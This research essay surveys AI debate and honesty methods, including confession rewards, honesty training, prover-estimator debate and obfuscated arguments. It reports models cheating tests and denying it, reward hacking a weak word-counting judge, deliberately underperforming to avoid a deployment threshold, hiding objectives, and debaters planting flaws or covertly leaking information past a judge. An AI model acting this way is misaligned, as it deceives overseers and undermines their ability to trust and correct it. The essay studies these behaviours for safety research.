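The experiment doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, because a habit of saying yes to customers would produce the same table. The experiment does show that training can separate what a model says from what it appears to believe, and people enforcing a rule against lying could try to detect that gap. The index would not flag a sincerely mistaken debater, because its claims follow its false beliefs. The index is also undefined for a single argument in which the debater asserts every step, because y never varies.

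### Rewarding admissions of fault

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can get extra reward for admitting it without losing any it got by cheating.

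A confession could fool its judge too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. It will do better by cheating. If it then denies cheating, it might fool the confession judge half of the time. But if it confesses, it can point to the code it used to cheat, which the judge can easily check. Honesty earns more reward whenever the judge accepts a true confession more than half of the time.

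An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge got worse at noticing failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. Almost all of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is good news about the model's honesty, but it means confessions are least reliable for sincere errors.

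Confessing would be harder for a debater with an obfuscated argument than for a model that tricked a test. The debater may be able to detect that its conclusion is false, but it has no faulty step to show. Suppose the confession judge accepts such an unsupported admission 40% of the time and a false claim that nothing is wrong 50% of the time. Denial would then be rewarded more often. Developers could avoid this by training the confession judge on questions with known answers, provided that this training generalised to harder questions.

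Confession could still help with the 100-step argument, because the debater could confess its 37% confidence without losing the debate, as long as the debate judge does not see the confession before ruling. But the bad argument would then keep its reward, so selection would go on favouring arguments like it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Developers could use confessions to reject particular answers or to find which questions produce bad arguments.

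In a later analysis of a newer training run, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to admit plainly when it had broken an instruction. The model may have checked more thoroughly rather than become more honest, but more thorough checking would help with mistakes it hadn't noticed. Results got worse on one test, where a score above 50% would stop the model's deployment, giving it a reason to underperform. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. So a confession can accurately describe what a model did without explaining why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer honestly about the faults developers ask about and not mention others.

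### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to admit simple factual errors and found that they would also reveal hidden objectives under questioning. The F1 score for detecting the objectives, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms, was 0.98, compared with 0 for a model without this training. But in these tests the model knew what it was hiding.

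Sincere mistakes are harder. The original method trains the model on conversations in which it gives a planted wrong answer half the time and then admits it. Models trained this way start giving more wrong answers. Hoping to avoid this, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in the 2026 post *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, replaced the planted errors with mistakes that GPT-4.1, the model they trained, had made itself. On questions that the untrained model usually answered correctly, the model trained on planted errors was wrong 48% of the time, and the model trained on its own mistakes was wrong 11% of the time.

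However, the second model's honesty carried over less well to new situations. In one test, the researchers told each model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on planted errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as with no honesty training.

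Chaurasia and colleagues also showed both models wrong answers and asked whether they were correct.

| | Trained on planted errors | Trained on its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong answers it would never give | 89% | 89% |
| Rejected wrong answers it does give | 27% | 47% |

Both models accepted most of their own kind of wrong answer. This is the closest evidence here on whether honesty training reveals sincere errors, but it concerns short factual answers rather than long arguments, and it comes from one model and mostly from single training runs.

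Strength of belief alone probably doesn't explain why training on a model's own mistakes worked less well. If a model can't learn to confess a mistake it still believes, training on mistakes it makes often should carry over less well than training on mistakes it makes rarely. The researchers compared mistakes that the model made rarely (13% of the time on average) and often (65%) and found almost no difference, though the test was small.

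*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't make the main model's answers worse. But the persona can report a flaw only if the main model represents the flaw or the persona can work it out.

### Which debaters each defence covers

The table below covers the four kinds of debater described at the start, for the case where developers can measure belief and reward honesty as intended.

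| | Rule against lying | Fuller standard of honesty | Confession | Liar's handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater who plants an error | yes, at the false step | yes | yes, and it can show the step | if the opponent can find the step |
| Dishonest debater in the physics debates | at the conclusion, but at few of the steps | yes, though it can't name the flaw | at the conclusion, with nothing to show as proof | no, because the opponent can't find the flaw |
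| Mathematician with a mistaken proof | no | only through the doubt she states | only through the doubt she states | no |
| Model that only repeats what earned reward (hypothetical) | if it doesn't believe what it says | if it can tell how it reached its answer | if it notices the fault when asked | uncertain, since a habit may take no effort |

The mathematician meets even the fuller standard if her stated confidence matches her record. For example, if she says she is 90% sure of each of her proofs and nine in ten are sound, she meets it even though one proof in ten is wrong.

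## Judging rules that do not depend on intent

Rules against dishonesty do not cover sincere mistakes, such as a mathematician's belief in a flawed proof. Instead of relying on such rules, developers could change how the judge scores debates, so that an argument receives little reward when neither debater can locate its flaw. Training would then no longer favour such arguments, whether or not the debater intended to deceive.

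A long, sound argument can look just like an obfuscated one, so a rule that rejects obfuscated arguments regardless of intent will also reject some sound ones unless it has a way to tell them apart.

### Undecided debates

The simplest rule lets the judge decline to choose. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research agenda in which a debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. This was meant to mitigate the obfuscated arguments problem, but the experiments in the update didn't test it because their judge had to pick one of two answers.

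An undecided debate misleads nobody, but its effect on training depends on the reward debaters get for it. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and an undecided debate 0. A debater who would lose a debate the judge could follow then does better by confusing the judge, so training still rewards confusion. Developers could count an undecided debate as a loss for whoever proposed the answer, but then a critic could win by confusing the judge.

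### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes a stricter approach:

1. One debater writes out its entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Where a step calls for human judgement, the debater predicts what a person would say.
2. The opponent points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

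*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post explaining the method, gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, the debater has to predict whether an expert would find a clear flaw in its methods, and the opponent can dispute any one of these predictions.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. In the basic version, the judge makes at most one human judgement, however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The opponent can check all the steps with about as much computation as it took to write them, so it can find any flaw, whether deliberate or accidental.

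The drawback is that an argument people can check might be too long to write, since a model may answer a question using shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of text. If the rules let debaters skip steps and expand only those the opponent challenges, obfuscated arguments become possible again.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way to expose obfuscated arguments. In a debate about the factors of a large number, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the factors of the product. If the copy claims to know the factors but gets them wrong, this shows that the debater claims to be able to answer questions it can't. But the opponent must create test questions that look like the real ones, which is computationally infeasible for some problems. The researchers acknowledged in the comments that they didn't know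 how to make the idea work in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the doubly-efficient approach to a single prover with no opponent.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate lets debaters skip steps but gives the opponent an easier job. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the protocol, which works roughly as follows:

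1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's first figure in the direction the prover named, the prover earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays the difference.
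5. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of the new probability.

For example, suppose the estimator first assigns a probability of 70% and the prover calls this too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply 50%, the prover earns 0.2 times the stake for that round. The stakes rise from round to round, so the human verdict counts most. The prover also earns a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer more strongly. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

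Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with 20 subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can tell that the conclusion is wrong and gives it a probability of 0%. It gives each subclaim 95% and adds that exactly one is false. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them.

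The prover has to pick a subclaim and say which way the 95% is wrong. If it says "too low", it earns 0.05 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.95 when it is false. Its average reward is

0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns nothing on average. So when neither player can locate the flaw, the estimator wins, in that the prover gets almost none of the reward an honest prover would get. The estimator doesn't need to explain its doubt, so it avoids the problem of a critic with a word limit that suspects a long argument but can't say where it fails.

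The result is the same if the prover sincerely believes all 20 subclaims. The debater in the previous section made 100 honest steps, which had a 37% chance of all being true. If the estimator agrees with that figure and the conclusion depends on every step, a prover in that position earns 37% of the full opening reward on average by answering "yes" and 63% by answering "no". The prover therefore does better by answering "no", whether or not anyone can measure what it believes.

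But the estimator needs some reason to doubt a mistaken proof. If neither player can tell it from the sound ones, the prover gets the same reward for it as for a sound proof. The estimator can then lower its probability for the mistaken proof only by lowering it for all proofs of that kind, including the sound ones.

### The two guarantees

Let d be the number of times the debate narrows to a subclaim, and let ρ measure how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. The main theorem has two parts:

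- **Completeness:** an honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin.

A prover who is wrong on a fifth of questions therefore gets at most about four fifths of the honest reward. Soundness holds on average over many questions, so a prover may still score well on an individual wrong answer. Soundness also holds no matter how sensitive the argument is, so the stability condition limits which correct answers can win but doesn't weaken the protection against wrong ones.

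The estimator should need only somewhat more effort than the prover. In the proof, its effort grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion billion for twenty. "Comparable effort" is therefore a fair description only when the prover splits each claim into a few parts. This is an upper limit, and an actual estimator might manage with much less. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure it uses to construct one requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator another way.

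Prover-estimator debate handles a sincere mistake more easily than a planted one. In the proof, the estimator can consult the prover as often as it needs to, which matters when the prover is scheming. If the prover in the 20-subclaim example had planted the flaw and the estimator couldn't find out where, the prover could always pick a true subclaim, say "too low" and earn 0.05. When a reader raised this kind of case under the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving replied that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. He suggested using the same or a similar model for both and letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context. He would not expect the guarantee to hold if the prover were much stronger.

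### Stability and its price

Under the stability condition, small errors in the subclaims' probabilities must not change the conclusion much. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong, however the errors overlap.

An argument that needs all 20 of its subclaims does badly by this standard. If each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true could be anything from 0% to 95%:

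| How the errors overlap | Chance that all 20 subclaims are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one subclaim is always false | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 36% |
| The subclaims are all true or all false together | 95% |

This lets a dishonest estimator attack a sound argument. It can say that the conclusion is certainly false, give each subclaim a 95% chance of being true, and claim that exactly one is wrong. These figures are consistent, and each subclaim's estimate is only five percentage points too low. An honest estimator facing an obfuscated argument would give the same figures.

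Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence are more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the conclusion, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. An estimator who calls the conclusion certainly false must therefore understate the probability that each supporting study is correct by an average of 25 percentage points. That is much harder to hide than the five points in the argument that needs all 20 subclaims. Here ρ is 4, compared with 20 for that argument.

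An earlier version of the paper incorrectly defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. The table shows the difference. If each subclaim is 95% likely given that all the earlier ones are true, the chance that all 20 are true is 36%, but overall probabilities of 95% don't determine that chance. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. The 2025 post describes the older version.

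The protocol rejects some correct arguments. A prover may know the right answer and be able to defend every subclaim, yet have only unstable arguments for it. Developers could raise ρ to accommodate these arguments, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d. With three rounds of narrowing, that means on the order of 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 8,000 when it is 20. At 8,000, the protocol is no better than searching every branch of the 20-subclaim argument. Mathematical proofs are a problem because a single false step can ruin them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having software check the mathematical subclaims and using the protocol for the rest.

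It is unclear how often the drawback would matter. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the answer. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could do this even for three pieces.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report. A judge could always have avoided being fooled in those examples by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the problem was to tell certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones.

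Irving agreed with her that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. He said his team hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for such arguments, but he didn't answer her point about the original examples. The post had already said it was unresolved whether most questions have stable arguments.

Her objection seems right about the protocol's usefulness. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long and fragile, so prover-estimator debate would probably have rejected many of them along with the dishonest ones. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The objection is weaker when the goal is to stop training from rewarding obfuscation, because the protocol then only needs to give obfuscated arguments little reward, even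 if some sound arguments also get little.

Li and colleagues prove that a protocol must make on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A protocol that made fewer queries would have to exploit some structure in how people judge.

Their own protocol, from October 2026, matches this limit and is simpler. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If a prover falsely claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support its conclusion, at least a quarter of the papers it cites must be wrong or fail to support it, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of exposing the false claim.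 If it claims that only 50 of 99 papers support its conclusion, a single bad paper would overturn the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50, so it instead objects that the argument is too sensitive.

This removes the advantage that a planted flaw gives the prover in prover-estimator debate. The opponent picks at random and doesn't need to know anything about the flaw, so knowing where it is doesn't help the prover. The guarantee also covers each question separately, rather than an average over many questions.

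### What the rules leave open

All these protocols ultimately rely on a person to judge a small claim. In a comment on the 2025 post, a reader asked what would happen if people consistently misjudged certain claims, for instance by finding cheerful ones more probable. The prover could choose subclaims that exploit this. Irving called it a big issue and said it may be possible to design protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error. Without such protocols, training could favour arguments that end in claims people misjudge, whether or not the prover intends it.

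A schemer may also have aims other than winning with a wrong answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which the debater states, at each step, how likely a person would be to say yes. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these figures, so a debater can shift them slightly in a consistent pattern to pass on information unrelated to the question, while still winning with the correct answer. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist across several rounds, which would limit the leak but give the judge more work. Their analysis is theoretical, but it shows that these rules make a debater's intent irrelevant only to the verdict.

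### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset in Wen and colleagues' study. Both players started as copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge.

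Training with the smallest model ran for up to 100 rounds, and each question had three debates. The estimator learned after every round from the judge's verdicts on the subclaims, using the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). The prover learned by reinforcement learning after every fifth round, so it had at most 20 rounds of updates. It earned reward for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

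Neither player learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative and barely changed from its starting point. The larger models did little better, though the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

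Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents fell into "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or into uninformative behaviour. The results support only the second description. The prover barely changed, so it hadn't learned to exploit anyone, and they write that replacing it with a frozen model would probably have made little difference. They also argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but they list small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among its likely causes. Their experiments can't separate these explanations.

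The study does show that models can fail to learn from incentives that are good on paper. The soundness guarantee depends on a capable estimator, and these estimators were poor even though they learned directly from verdicts on subclaims. But the study provides almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments, because Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation and their debates were too shallow to give it much chance to arise. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable and training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate. They would test the protocol on deep arguments with hidden flaws only once joint training is stable.
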